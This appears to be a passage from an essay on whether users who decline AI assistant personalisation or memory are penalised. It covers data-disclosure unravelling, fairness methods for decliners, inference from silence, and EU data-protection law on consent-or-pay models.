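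The definition of *G* reflects one position in this dispute, because it compares the service decliners get with the service the provider could give them at the same cost. The result is the same whether the features are on or off by default, and a provider can't improve it by making the service worse for everyone before introducing the choice. But the comparison doesn't establish what the provider owes its users. A penalty in this sense may be lawful or even fair, so whether it is justified needs a separate argument.

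### When one person's disclosure puts pressure on others

Peppet argues that some people's decisions to share can disadvantage anyone else who refuses. The standard illustration is a seller with a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The seller may stay silent about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer can count the oranges after delivery. A seller with a full crate will say so to get the full price. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 discloses too, and so on down to a single orange.

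Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen quickly. Suppose crates hold 1 to 100 oranges, with each number equally common, and buyers pay a silent seller for the average crate among those who stay silent. That average starts at 50.5, so every seller with 51 or more oranges gains by disclosing. The average among the rest is 25.5, so those with 26 or more disclose too. After seven rounds, only sellers with one orange have nothing to gain from disclosing.

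Peppet's main example is an insurance programme in which drivers who installed a monitor could save up to 25% on their premiums. Good drivers join early because they have the most to gain. As they leave the unmonitored pool, the insurer has more reason to suspect the drivers who remain, until refusing the monitor looks like an admission of bad driving. An executive at a company installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León similarly predicted that everyone would eventually opt in, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

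Pressure to disclose can arise without any company applying it deliberately. One of Peppet's students was frustrated to learn that another woman was telling employers in interviews that she didn't want children in the next five years. The other female candidates then had to say something similar or risk employers drawing conclusions from their silence.

Privacy law often aims to give people control over their information, but Peppet argues that this control makes unravelling possible, because a firm can reward people only for disclosing information they control. Even when each disclosure is informed and voluntary by the usual tests, people who would have preferred not to disclose still end up worse off, which is a serious objection to relying on consent alone.

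Peppet acknowledges several limits to unravelling. People must be able to verify and share the information with little expense or effort, and those who receive it must know what to look for. The argument applies less directly to an assistant than to an insurer. A meal planner doesn't need to rank its users from best to worst, and turning off its memory isn't evidence that a user would rank low. Unravelling becomes more likely if a provider uses the same account to decide which users are valuable to advertisers or likely to break its rules, or if an employer or insurer asks to see what the assistant remembers.

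### Discounts and surcharges

Providers have a reasonable case for rewarding people who share data. A monitored driver may drive more carefully, and one driver Peppet quotes credits the monitor with keeping him on his best behaviour. If the insurer then pays for fewer accidents, the savings can fund the discount. Peppet also sets out the argument that bad drivers have no right to hide their habits and let careful drivers subsidise them.

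Suppose half of an insurer's drivers cost it $800 a year each and half cost $1,200, but they look identical on their base data. Ignoring overheads and profit, the insurer charges everyone $1,000. If all the cheaper drivers accept a monitor and pay $800, the insurer loses $200 a year on each of the others until it raises their premium to $1,200. Judged by the base data alone, the increase is a penalty for refusing, but the insurer is only charging what the remaining group costs. It can't keep the old price for drivers who refuse and give the full discount to those who accept unless monitoring reduces accidents or somebody else pays. A careful driver who refuses the monitor for privacy reasons has the strongest complaint, because they would also pay $1,200 despite costing the insurer only $800.

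This defence doesn't work well for assistants, because declining personalisation doesn't make a user more expensive to serve. A provider can argue more plausibly that users who share their data bring in more money, through better-targeted ads or useful training data, and that it is fair to pass some of that money on to them.

A discount and a surcharge can produce identical prices, so calling the difference a discount doesn't show that decliners avoid a penalty. One assistant might cost $20 a month with $5 off for users who share their data. Another might cost $15 with a $5 surcharge for users who don't. In both cases, sharers pay $15 and decliners pay $20. Whether decliners are penalised depends on what the provider would charge for a generic service if it earned nothing from anyone's data. If it would charge $20, decliners are paying the ordinary price and sharers are getting a real discount.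 If it would charge $17, decliners are forgoing a $2 discount and paying a $3 penalty.

Rules that depend on whether a price difference is called a bonus or a penalty are easy to get around. Leemann and colleagues note that many countries prohibit insurers from raising the base premium for customers who withhold data but let them give a bonus to those who share it. An insurer could comply by raising everyone's premium from $1,000 to $1,100 this year and offering sharers $100 off next year. Sharers would then pay $1,000 again, while everyone else would still pay $1,100.

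## Prediction models that do not hold silence against a user

A ban on surcharges for withholding data is hard to enforce when the surcharge comes from a prediction model. An insurer's pricing model can learn from past customers to treat a missing fitness score as a sign of higher risk, which raises the price for people who decline to share one without anyone at the company deciding to charge them more.

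Computer scientists have proposed two kinds of protection for people who refuse to share data. One removes the information contained in the refusal itself, and the other guarantees these people predictions at least as accurate as a generic model's. Both apply to models that predict a single number or category, such as a customer's treatment costs or whether a patient will survive, so their implications for an assistant that writes meal plans are not immediately clear.

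### Ignoring the refusal itself

Leemann and colleagues call their standard Protected User Consent. It distinguishes three kinds of information. Base features, *b*, are facts every customer must provide, such as age and state of residence. The optional feature, *z*, is something a customer may withhold, such as a fitness score from an app. Availability, *a*, equals 1 if the customer shared the optional feature and 0 if not.

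Their illustration includes three customers in New South Wales with the same basic plan. One shared a fitness score of 87% and cost the insurer $3,000, another shared a score of 92% and cost $5,000, and the third shared no score and cost $64,000. A flexible model fitted to these records in the usual way predicts $64,000 for the next such customer who keeps the score private. A model trained without any fitness scores predicts $24,000, the average of all three, so the refusal alone adds $40,000 to the customer's predicted cost.

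Deleting the column that records availability wouldn't help, because the missing score carries the same information. Leemann and colleagues instead limit how well the model can perform for decliners. It may use only their base features, and its average error must be no lower than that of the best model built on everyone's base features. They require this minimum error because a model that beats the benchmark on decliners must have inferred something about them that they did not disclose.

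The most accurate predictor that obeys the rule is

*f* = E[*Y* | *b*] when *a* = 0

*f* = E[*Y* | *b*, *a* = 1, *z*] when *a* = 1

where *Y* is the outcome, such as treatment costs, and E[*Y* | …] is its average among people who match the description after the bar. A decliner's prediction is therefore the average for everyone with the same base features, including those who shared. A sharer's prediction also uses the optional feature.

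To train such a model, the researchers change the data, not the learning algorithm. For each customer who shared a score, they add a copy of the record with the same base features and cost but a blank score. In New South Wales, the model trains on three blank-score records with costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, and learns to predict their average, $24,000. With several optional features, the number of possible copies doubles with each one a person shares, so the researchers can sample copies instead. They draw people more often if they shared more features, and delete each shared feature with a probability of one half.

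The researchers tested this on eight public datasets. On income data with working hours as the optional feature, an ordinary model's predictions for decliners were 18.8% lower than their base features justified (the "almost 20%" figure). With the added copies, the predictions were 1.2% higher than those features justified. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, 51% of decliners received the favourable prediction with base features alone, 33% with an ordinary model and 51% with the added copies.

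These results show that ordinary training can penalise silence and that the method largely removes the penalty. They don't show how large the penalty is for real customers, because nobody in the data had refused to share anything. In six datasets the researchers deleted values themselves, with a probability that depended on the value, so the size of the gap partly reflects how they deleted them. The other two datasets, on horses with colic and a water treatment plant, had naturally missing values and smaller gaps of 5.2 and 2.6 percentage points, the latter within its margin of uncertainty.

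The method matters only when decliners differ from sharers in ways the base features don't capture. If two people with the same base features are equally likely to decline even when their costs differ, an ordinary model already gives the protected prediction.

Protection also reduces accuracy somewhat. In a test where people shared data only if it helped them, a diabetes model had an error rate of 29.3% without glucose readings, 23.4% with ordinary use of the readings, and 26.6% with protection. The protected model therefore kept a little under half of the improvement from the readings. It kept nearly all of the improvement on another dataset with five optional features, where the corresponding error rates were 18.0%, 15.2% and 15.3%.

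*Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) trains models to avoid using a feature for people who lack it when other information is enough. This would help a doctor whose patient has not had a certain test. The method makes a model less dependent on what people withhold, but it protects them less than Leemann and colleagues' rule, which specifies what a decliner's prediction has to be.

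### Who covers the cost

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers with identical base features. Sixty share their fitness data and cost $4,000 each, while 40 decline and cost $9,000 each, for a total of $600,000. If the insurer's model uses the refusal as a predictor, decliners pay $9,000 each. Under the protected rule, they each pay $6,000, the average cost for all 100 customers. If sharers pay $4,000 on average, the insurer collects $240,000 from each group, which leaves it $120,000 short.

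| Who covers the $120,000 | Each sharer pays | Each decliner pays |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer or a public fund | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| All customers equally | $5,200 | $7,200 |
| Sharers only | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Decliners only | $4,000 | $9,000 |

Whichever group covers the whole gap loses its benefit, which is the discount for sharers and the protection for decliners. To keep some of both without outside money, the two groups have to split the cost.

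Leemann and colleagues prove that the protected model is at least as accurate as a model that ignores the optional feature. They present this as evidence that the interests of insurers, sharers and decliners are compatible. But the proof covers only accuracy, and the insurer also needs to break even. In the example, charging everyone $6,000 gives an average squared error of 6 million. The protected prices reduce this by 40%, to 3.6 million, but the insurer goes from breaking even to losing $120,000. Under the single price, the overcharges to sharers covered the undercharges to decliners, and the protected model removes only the overcharges.

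If *q* is the share of customers who decline, and decliners cost *d* more than sharers on average, the shortfall per customer is *q*(1 − *q*)*d*. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $1,200. For a given *d*, the shortfall is largest when half of customers decline and approaches zero as nearly everyone makes the same choice. Since an assistant's decliners cost no more to serve than other users, its provider should find the rule easier to afford than an insurer would.

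Another fairness standard, conditional statistical parity, would benefit decliners more in this example. It requires their average prediction to match that of sharers with the same base features, so decliners would pay $4,000 and the shortfall would grow to $200,000. Leemann and colleagues reject it because it can make predictions less accurate than ignoring the optional data, as it does here, where the average squared error rises to 10 million.

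The protected rule can also stop unravelling. In the earlier example of sealed crates of oranges, a buyer bound by the rule would pay every silent seller for 50.5 oranges, however many others disclosed. Sellers with 51 or more would still disclose, but the rest could stay silent without the price falling. The buyer would overpay, because the silent sellers' crates would hold only 25.5 oranges on average.

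How much a refusal reveals also depends on what people know when they choose. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026), an economic analysis, considers a seller who could learn about some buyers from another buyer's disclosure. Before anyone knows what the disclosure will show, each of these buyers decides whether the seller may use it to set their price. If they refuse, the seller must set the price from its estimate without the disclosure. Their decisions depend only on public facts, so a refusal reveals nothing new. Users deciding whether to connect their email to an assistant, however, already have a good idea of what is in it, so their refusal may reveal something about its contents.

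### Letting people choose the more accurate model

Sharing personal information can also give people worse predictions than declining would. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 101 people and two personal attributes, age and sex. The generic model predicts a negative outcome for everyone, while the personalised model predicts a positive outcome for everyone except younger men.

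| Group | People | True outcome | Errors, generic | Errors, personalised | Errors with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 24 | Negative | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | Positive | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Younger men | 27 | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 | 0 |

Personalisation roughly halves the errors, but all the remaining errors affect older women, for whom the generic model was always right. Younger men get correct predictions from both models, so they gain nothing by disclosing their age and sex. If both groups can opt out and use the generic model, there are no errors, and about half the people keep their information private.

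A model that gives age one fixed weight and sex another can't fit this pattern, because being older predicts opposite outcomes for women and men. It makes the fewest errors by misclassifying the smallest group. A model that treated each combination of age and sex separately would also make no errors here, so giving users a choice is not the only remedy.

Joren and colleagues call a model that lets people choose whether to share personal information a participatory system, and they require two guarantees. Incentive compatibility means that sharing a piece of information must reduce the expected error for the group that shares it. Baseline performance means that people who opt out must get predictions at least as accurate, on average, as those of a generic model trained without the personal attributes. If quality is measured by accuracy, the second guarantee is close to a ban on penalising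 people who opt out.

To meet the first guarantee, the system removes useless questions, a step called pruning. Before release, software tests each question on data set aside earlier and keeps it only if there is good evidence that answering improves predictions for the people asked. In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, patients over 30 who had reported having HIV could expect 21.5% fewer errors if they also reported their age. Patients under 30 with HIV could expect no improvement, so the system dropped that option. The system shows users the estimated gains before they answer.

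Pruning doesn't stop silence from being informative. After a patient reports having HIV, the only option left may be to report an age over 30. If everyone who would benefit from reporting it does so, a patient who doesn't is probably under 30. The baseline guarantee doesn't prevent this inference either, because it sets a minimum accuracy but doesn't limit what the model may infer.

This is the main difference from Protected User Consent. In the insurance example, $9,000 is a more accurate prediction of a decliner's cost than $6,000, so a guarantee of accuracy alone would allow the higher figure. Joren and colleagues assume that people prefer accurate predictions, but acknowledge exceptions, such as when predictions of organ failure decide who gets a transplant. The assumption suits a patient who wants a diagnosis, but not a customer whose premium depends on the prediction. An assistant might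 need both protections, since users want correct medical information but would rather the assistant did not draw conclusions from their privacy settings.

### Why filling in the blanks breaks the guarantee

A provider could let people decline and then have software guess what they withheld, which is called imputation. This can break the baseline guarantee even when every guess is correct. If an older woman in the example declines and the software correctly guesses her age and sex, the personalised model gets her outcome wrong, whereas the generic model would have got it right. Wrong guesses add further errors. If the software mistakes a younger man for an older one, he also gets a wrong prediction that the generic model would have avoided.

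Imputation also undermines the purpose of asking. A patient who declines to report their HIV status has reason to object if the hospital's software estimates it anyway, even when the resulting prediction is accurate.

Joren and colleagues tested imputation on six sets of clinical records by filling in each missing attribute from the most similar patients. For the intensive-care model with a separate category for each combination of attributes, the error rate was 20.7% when patients reported their attributes and 29.4% when the software guessed them. The error rate with guessed attributes was 7.7 percentage points higher than that of a generic model.

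They also compared a conventional personalised model with two participatory systems. The simpler one offers an all-or-nothing choice between that model and a generic one. The other presents its questions one at a time and can use different models for different groups.

| Clinical dataset | Error, conventional | Error, all-or-nothing choice | Error, step-by-step questions | Share of personal attributes requested, step by step |
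|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Cardiac patients, eICU database | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 83% |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC database | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 92% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 58% |
| Intensive care | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 75% |

The step-by-step system was more accurate on every dataset while requesting less information. But the all-or-nothing choice on its own never changed the error rate by more than 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from using more models, and a hospital could do that without offering patients any choice.

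The stronger evidence for offering a choice comes from comparing groups. Across the six datasets, the conventional model left ten of the 38 groups detectably worse off than a generic model did, while the step-by-step system left one worse off. For lung cancer, the all-or-nothing system dropped all its personal questions and still did slightly better than the conventional model. The researchers used a lenient statistical test, so chance could explain a few of the ten. They also assumed that patients would share whatever improved their predictions, and did not test how real patients would respond to the choice.

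### Finding out who is worse off

Pruning works only if the provider can tell which groups benefit, and this often requires more data than the provider has. The test portion of the eICU dataset has about 268 patients in eight groups, or about 34 per group. With so few patients per group, failing to detect harm is weak evidence that there was none.

*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this problem. It measures a group's benefit from personalisation as the generic model's error for that group minus the personalised model's error. The overall benefit is that of the group that gains least, so a negative value means that personalisation makes predictions worse for at least one group.

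They applied this to a model that predicts whether a patient will stay in critical care for more than three days. Adding age and race reduced the error rate by 0.26 percentage points overall, but raised it by 2.16 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. Despite these differences, they concluded that the data could not establish whether personalisation helped or harmed. They calculated that any test on this dataset for the 0.2-point benefit they were looking for could have an error probability above 40%, when a coin toss would give 50%.

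Their formula gives the minimum group size for a reliable test. Two yes-or-no attributes produce four groups, and each group needs at least about 16,000 people for the test to detect a benefit of one percentage point in a yes-or-no prediction, while accepting a 25% chance of error. A large assistant has enough users for that. But each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and a profile with 30 such attributes allows more than a billion combinations. A provider could check whether personalisation harms women or older users, but it could not run that check for every combination of attributes in its profiles.

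A small measured effect can also hide large differences between topics. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added user profiles to prompts, inappropriate agreement rose by 11.6 percentage points on questions about the nature of AI and by 5.2 points on factual questions. An assistant would therefore need separate estimates, by topic as well as by group, of what users gain or lose by sharing.

### When there is no single right answer

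The training method behind Protected User Consent is hard to copy in an AI assistant. An insurer eventually learns what each customer cost, but there is no true value to check a meal plan against. Costs can still be averaged after the fitness scores are removed from three customers' records. But a vegetarian's menu and a steak lover's menu have no useful average, and a model trained on them without the users' profiles might learn to guess at random whether a user is vegetarian. A good generic answer might offer a mixture of dishes or ask about diet, and someone has to decide which is better.

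Accuracy is also a small part of what users care about. Hong and colleagues built their test from conversations in which users expressed dissatisfaction. Factual errors accounted for 6.8% of the failures, while excessive length, misunderstood requests and incomplete work together accounted for 63.8%. Guaranteeing equally accurate facts to users who decline personalisation would therefore leave most of the quality of their service unprotected.

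The method transfers more easily if the model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, because preferences can be averaged. The PRISM-X training method used a generic embedding alongside each user's own, which is similar to adding a copy of each record with the optional data removed. But everyone in the training data had agreed to share their ratings, so the generic version reflects the preferences of people who share. People who decline may have different preferences, and a provider that respects their refusal will have less data to check whether they do.

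Other people's data can still improve the generic service. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of a user's past behaviour before tasks such as tagging films or writing headlines in the user's style. They measured how much the records raised the model's probability of producing the user's actual answer. When they replaced the user's records with similar ones from other people, nearly 60% of the gain remained. Much of the benefit apparently came from seeing a relevant example, whoever had written it. A provider with permission to use such examples could also use them for users who decline personalisation, so withholding them would penalise those users rather than simply leave them without the benefits of sharing their own data.

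Liu and colleagues also developed a counterpart to pruning, software that adds one record at a time to the prompt and stops when it predicts that another would not be worth including. Without such a limit, the profile did worse than no profile in 23.2% of cases with five records and 31.7% with ten. Adding three records beyond the software's stopping point helped in 9.9% of cases and did harm in 35.9%.

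Liu and colleagues' software protects the quality of the answer but does much less for privacy than Joren and colleagues' pruning. A participatory system never requests information that would not help, whereas Liu and colleagues' software searches the user's stored history before filtering it. The user has already handed over the data, even when the software uses none of it.

Researchers can also look for groups that lose out, which doesn't require deciding on a single best answer. Wang and colleagues measured how many useful options personalised answers leave out, and compared the omissions for people with and without a given attribute. If a model omits nursing for 30% of the men it would suit and 10% of the women it would suit, the difference is 20 percentage points. Someone still has to judge which careers would suit whom, but that is easier than writing the ideal answer for each person.

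### Traits inferred from wording

Protected User Consent allows a model to use anything it can infer from the base features. These might be age and state of residence for an insurer, but for an assistant they include every word of the user's message, which can reveal far more. A language model could therefore draw no conclusions from a user's refusal and still treat them according to a trait they never mentioned.

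Language models adapt their answers in this way. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) includes a conversation in which a man discusses clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies, and Gemma 2 9B classifies him as a woman. For some groups, such inferences persisted even after users explicitly described themselves differently. The quality of the answers may change too. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT responds to users' inferred politics, cites earlier research showing that models draw on stereotypes about race, disability, income, gender and age.

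Turning memory off limits these inferences to the current conversation but doesn't prevent them. Telling the model to ignore demographics may not be enough either. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. They found a pattern of activity inside the models that tracked the change in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing this pattern often reduced the cues' influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and it largely preserved performance on general tests.

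Removing a trait's influence could become a useful protection, but it is imprecise. How well the researchers could do this without disturbing another trait's influence depended heavily on the model and the trait. Someone who wants medical advice suited to their age but free of assumptions about their gender might not be able to get it. Some inferences are also welcome, as when an assistant gives simpler explanations to someone who writes like a child.

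### Empty profiles and refusals in conversation

Assistants have an advantage over insurers because their software assembles each prompt from scratch and can leave out any sign that the user declined, whereas an insurer's form has a blank where the fitness score should be. A note that memory is off might affect the model's response, but without one, a decliner's prompt can look exactly like that of a new user who has no memories yet. The developer would still need to train the model on enough prompts without profiles, since a model trained mostly on prompts with profiles may do poorly without one.

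The software can't hide a refusal that the user makes in conversation. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with characteristics from US census records, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. They then asked the assistant's model to infer 24 personal attributes from its notes. In some runs, a filter stopped the users from stating any of these attributes directly, but they could still decline to discuss them.

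In those runs, users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured users did. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered". Its accuracy rose for uninsured users and fell for insured ones, and the two changes differed by 33 points. The difference was 30 points for not being a citizen and 21 points for having a disability. Users who declined to answer therefore risked either revealing a sensitive fact or having the model wrongly attribute one to them.

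Here a language model drew inferences from users' silence, though the case differs in some ways from the insurance one. Another language model played the users, and real people may refuse for more varied reasons, which would make their silence less revealing. The researchers measured what the model inferred but did not show that it gave worse answers as a result. But if an assistant stores such a guess, it can affect later conversations, and the user can correct it only by disclosing what they wanted to keep private.

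The most successful remedy Kaneko and colleagues tested was instructing the assistant not to state or assume users' personal attributes, or ask users to confirm them, unless the users mentioned them first. In tests on two open models, this reduced correct inferences to about the level of an assistant without memory. Helpfulness ratings did not change, and the assistant kept most of the improvement in its ability to follow on from earlier conversations. Anonymising users' messages also reduced the inferences but lost nearly all of that improvement. The instruction probably helps in part because users have less need to refuse when the assistant doesn't bring the subject up.

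Users who decline personalisation could benefit from the same instruction. In the simulations without it, the assistant without memory stated or assumed something about the user that nothing in the conversation supported in 10.9% of its replies, compared with 7.1% for the assistant with memory.

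## Laws on refusing without detriment

Technical protections for users who decline personalisation are voluntary, but some laws limit how providers can treat these users. Suppose an assistant allows 100 messages a day for users who accept memory and 50 for those who refuse. It could answer the 51st message without any record of the user, so the lower limit is a penalty for refusing rather than the loss of a benefit that depends on memory. Whether this is legal depends on where the user lives, how large the provider is and, in Europe, which legal justification the provider has chosen for memory.

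### When memory needs consent

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Those that could realistically apply to an assistant's memory are consent, contract and legitimate interest.

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. A provider that turns memory on by default can't base it on consent, because a user who leaves the setting alone has taken no such action. Article 7 requires the provider to be able to prove that the user consented, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Under the same article, anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether the service was made conditional on consent to processing that it doesn't need.

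The word "detriment" comes from Recital 42 of the GDPR, under which consent is not freely given if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs printed before the articles. They don't create duties on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

| Legal basis | What the provider must show | What an unwilling user can do | Protection from detriment |
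|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user agreed freely, by a clear action | Refuse, or withdraw at any time | Yes, under Recital 42 |
| Contract | It can't deliver the main service without the data | Stop using the service | None specific to refusal |
| Legitimate interest | It needs the data for a lawful aim that the user's rights don't outweigh | Object under Article 21 | Only the general duty of fairness |

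The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted the contract basis narrowly in its July 2023 judgment on Meta (case C-252/21). It held that personalised content is useful to a social network's users but does not appear necessary for providing the network. The same reasoning probably applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work with memory off. A company selling an AI diary or companion whose main attraction is its memory would have a better argument that personalisation is necessary.

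Legitimate interest is harder to rule out. Much depends on what users can reasonably expect, and the Court held that Facebook's users could not expect personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion on AI models that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. Users may well expect an assistant to recall a recipe they discussed yesterday, but they are less likely to expect it to compile notes on their fears and relationships over a year.

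A legitimate interest is also not enough to process data about health, religion and the other specially protected categories. Article 9 prohibits this unless an exception applies, and the realistic one for a consumer assistant is explicit consent. The Court added in the Meta case that the prohibition covers the whole set if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them. Dash and colleagues found at least one memory containing specially protected data for about half of their participants, so a provider that saves whatever comes up will struggle to do without consent. Claude's practice of leaving sensitive topics out until the user agrees reduces this problem, provided that its filter works.

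The legal basis matters to users who decline because Recital 42 covers only consent. If the provider relies on legitimate interest, a user who doesn't want memory can object, and the provider must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. But Article 21 does not expressly ban halving the objector's message limit. A regulator would have to argue that the lower limit breaches the much vaguer duty of fairness in Article 5. A provider that turns memory on without asking therefore has less specific duties towards people who refuse than one that asks first. Google relies on both bases in its privacy notice, so Gemini users may not know which protection they have.

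### The Court's "equivalent alternative"

The Meta case began as a competition dispute. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from Meta's other services and outside websites unless users agreed. Until then, people could join Facebook only by accepting terms that allowed the combination. Meta challenged the order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the GDPR.

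The Court held that users of a dominant company can still give valid consent. But dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, and the company has to prove that they did. Users must be able to keep using the service if they refuse processing that the contract doesn't require, so the company must offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing.

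Meta treated this phrase as permission to charge people who refused tracking, while regulators put more weight on the conditions attached to the fee. The French and German versions use expressions closer to "where appropriate" than to "if necessary", so a company may not have to prove that it couldn't survive without the fee, but it does need some justification for charging one.

Users of the assistant with the halved limit are better off than Facebook's users were, because they can refuse memory and keep the service. But a service with half the messages is hardly equivalent. The provider might argue that the lower limit is a kind of fee. That argument would be more convincing if memory helped pay for the service, for example by making ads more valuable. If memory brings in no money, the provider loses no revenue when users refuse it, so a fee would have nothing to replace.

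### How the EDPB judges a free choice

In November 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to choose between personalised ads and a paid subscription. Regulators in the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg asked the EDPB whether people could validly consent under such "consent or pay" models. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) that, in most cases, large platforms can't obtain valid consent if tracking and payment are the only two options.

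The opinion covers only large online platforms and behavioural advertising (ads based on a profile of someone's activity), so it applies to an assistant's memory only by analogy. However, its four criteria for a free choice (conditionality, detriment, imbalance of power and granularity) come from the general rules on consent, so a regulator would probably apply them to memory too.

A company can avoid conditionality by offering an equivalent version of its service. The EDPB accepts a version as equivalent in principle if its only differences are those the missing data makes unavoidable. This closely matches the distinction between a forgone gain and a penalty. An assistant without memory can't allow for a nut allergy that the user hasn't mentioned in the current chat, so that loss is acceptable. It can still answer 100 messages, so cutting the limit to 50 fails the test. The EDPB's test doesn't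 hold the provider's costs constant, unlike the definition of the generic service used so far. A provider that found the alternative expensive to run would have to argue for a fee.

The EDPB also advises caution about adding extra features to the alternative. Offering 200 messages a day to users who decline would push people to refuse, which also interferes with free choice.

The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent include two examples about detriment that fit assistants well. In the first, a lifestyle app asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need to work. A user agrees but later withdraws her consent, and the app then works only to a limited extent, which the EDPB counts as detriment. In the second, a fashion retailer uses a customer's shopping preferences to tailor discounts. When he withdraws consent, he goes back to receiving general discounts, and the EDPB accepts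 this because he has lost only a permissible incentive. An assistant that stops suggesting suitable recipes is similarly withdrawing a tailored benefit, but halving the message limit is more like restricting the app.

It is less clear how large a loss must be to count as detriment. The EDPB refers to "significant negative consequences", but also to "any element of compulsion, pressure or inability to exercise free will", which suggests a lower threshold. Someone who sends ten messages a day would never reach a limit of 50, but a student who sends 80 on the night before an exam might turn memory on just to finish revising. The provider bears the burden of proof and would find it hard to show that users like this student consented freely.

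If there is a clear imbalance of power, the EDPB accepts consent only in exceptional circumstances, and the company must prove that refusing has no "adverse consequences at all". A company can have such power without being dominant under competition law. The main test is whether its market position, perhaps with other factors, leaves users feeling that they have no realistic alternative.

Assistants are easier to leave than social networks in one respect, because people can move from ChatGPT to Claude without persuading their friends to join them. But the EDPB says search history and saved preferences can tie people to a platform, and an assistant's memory can have the same effect. The EDPB is also wary of services that attract people for free and later ask them to pay or consent. A provider can't defend a poor alternative by pointing to a competitor's better one, because the EDPB considers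 only alternatives from the same company.

Granularity means asking for separate consent for each purpose. According to the EDPB, a platform may not use one request to cover personalised content, personalised ads and improvements to the service. The EDPB also considers "personalisation" too broad to describe a purpose, and objects to describing only the advantages when there are other consequences such as profiling. Gemini's "Supercharge" headline would therefore need a fuller explanation before the user agreed. Google's Keep activity setting, which ties training to features that don't need it, is also hard to reconcile with granularity where Google relies on consent.

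If a user suffers detriment for withdrawing consent, the EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data it collected on that basis. A provider might halve the usage limit for users who turn memory off so that more people share their data. By the same logic, users who keep memory on to avoid the lower limit have not consented freely either, so the provider could have to delete much of that data.

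### The dispute over a free third option

The EDPB recommends that platforms which charge for a version without behavioural advertising also consider offering a free one with less intrusive ads. These could be contextual ads, or ads on topics that users pick from a list.

Meta and advertising groups object that this adds a duty the law does not contain. The Court of Justice accepted that a company may charge an appropriate fee, and no article of the GDPR requires a company to give its service away. The EDPB acknowledges that platforms are not obliged to always offer services free of charge. But it also says they will usually fail to obtain valid consent without a further option, and companies can't safely treat this as optional advice when it comes from the people who enforce the law.

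The objection therefore fairly describes the opinion's practical effect. The EDPB replies that the Court's remark about a fee mainly addressed conditionality, and that consent must also meet the other criteria. A price that one user barely notices may leave another with no real choice, so it makes sense to consider what other options users have if they decline. The EDPB also argues that companies must not turn data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off".

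Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the opinion. In April 2025 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the opinion is not legally binding, so it did not rule on Meta's objections.

The halved message limit raises the same issue without involving payment. If the provider sold a subscription that restored the missing 50 messages, users would have to accept memory, pay, or manage with half the messages. That is better than losing access altogether, but the free option would still be worse for reasons unrelated to the missing data.

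### What the Digital Markets Act required of Meta

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law for "gatekeepers", very large technology companies whose main services the European Commission has designated. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent that meets the GDPR's standard before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or uses such data across services that it provides separately. It can't rely on contract or legitimate interest instead. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose no more than once within a year.

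The DMA is also more explicit than the GDPR about the quality of the alternative. Under Recital 37, the less personalised version should not be worse unless the gatekeeper's inability to process the data directly causes the difference. Article 13(6) bars gatekeepers from degrading a designated service for people who use the choices the law gives them.

The Commission applied these rules to Meta's November 2023 model. The Current, an advertising trade publication, reports that in preliminary findings in June 2024 the Commission criticised a "binary choice" that did not include a less personalised but equivalent version. The Commission confirmed the breach in April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million.

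By then Meta had changed the model. According to BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, the Commission reserved its decision on the new version, and Meta made further changes under the threat of periodic penalty payments. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Meta committed to offering EU users a new choice about personalised ads in January 2026.

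| From | What EU users could choose | The Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Personalised ads, or a subscription without ads from €9.99 a month | Breach of the DMA and a €200 million fine |
| November 2024 | The same two options, with the subscription cut to €5.99, or free use with less personalised ads | No decision in April 2025 |
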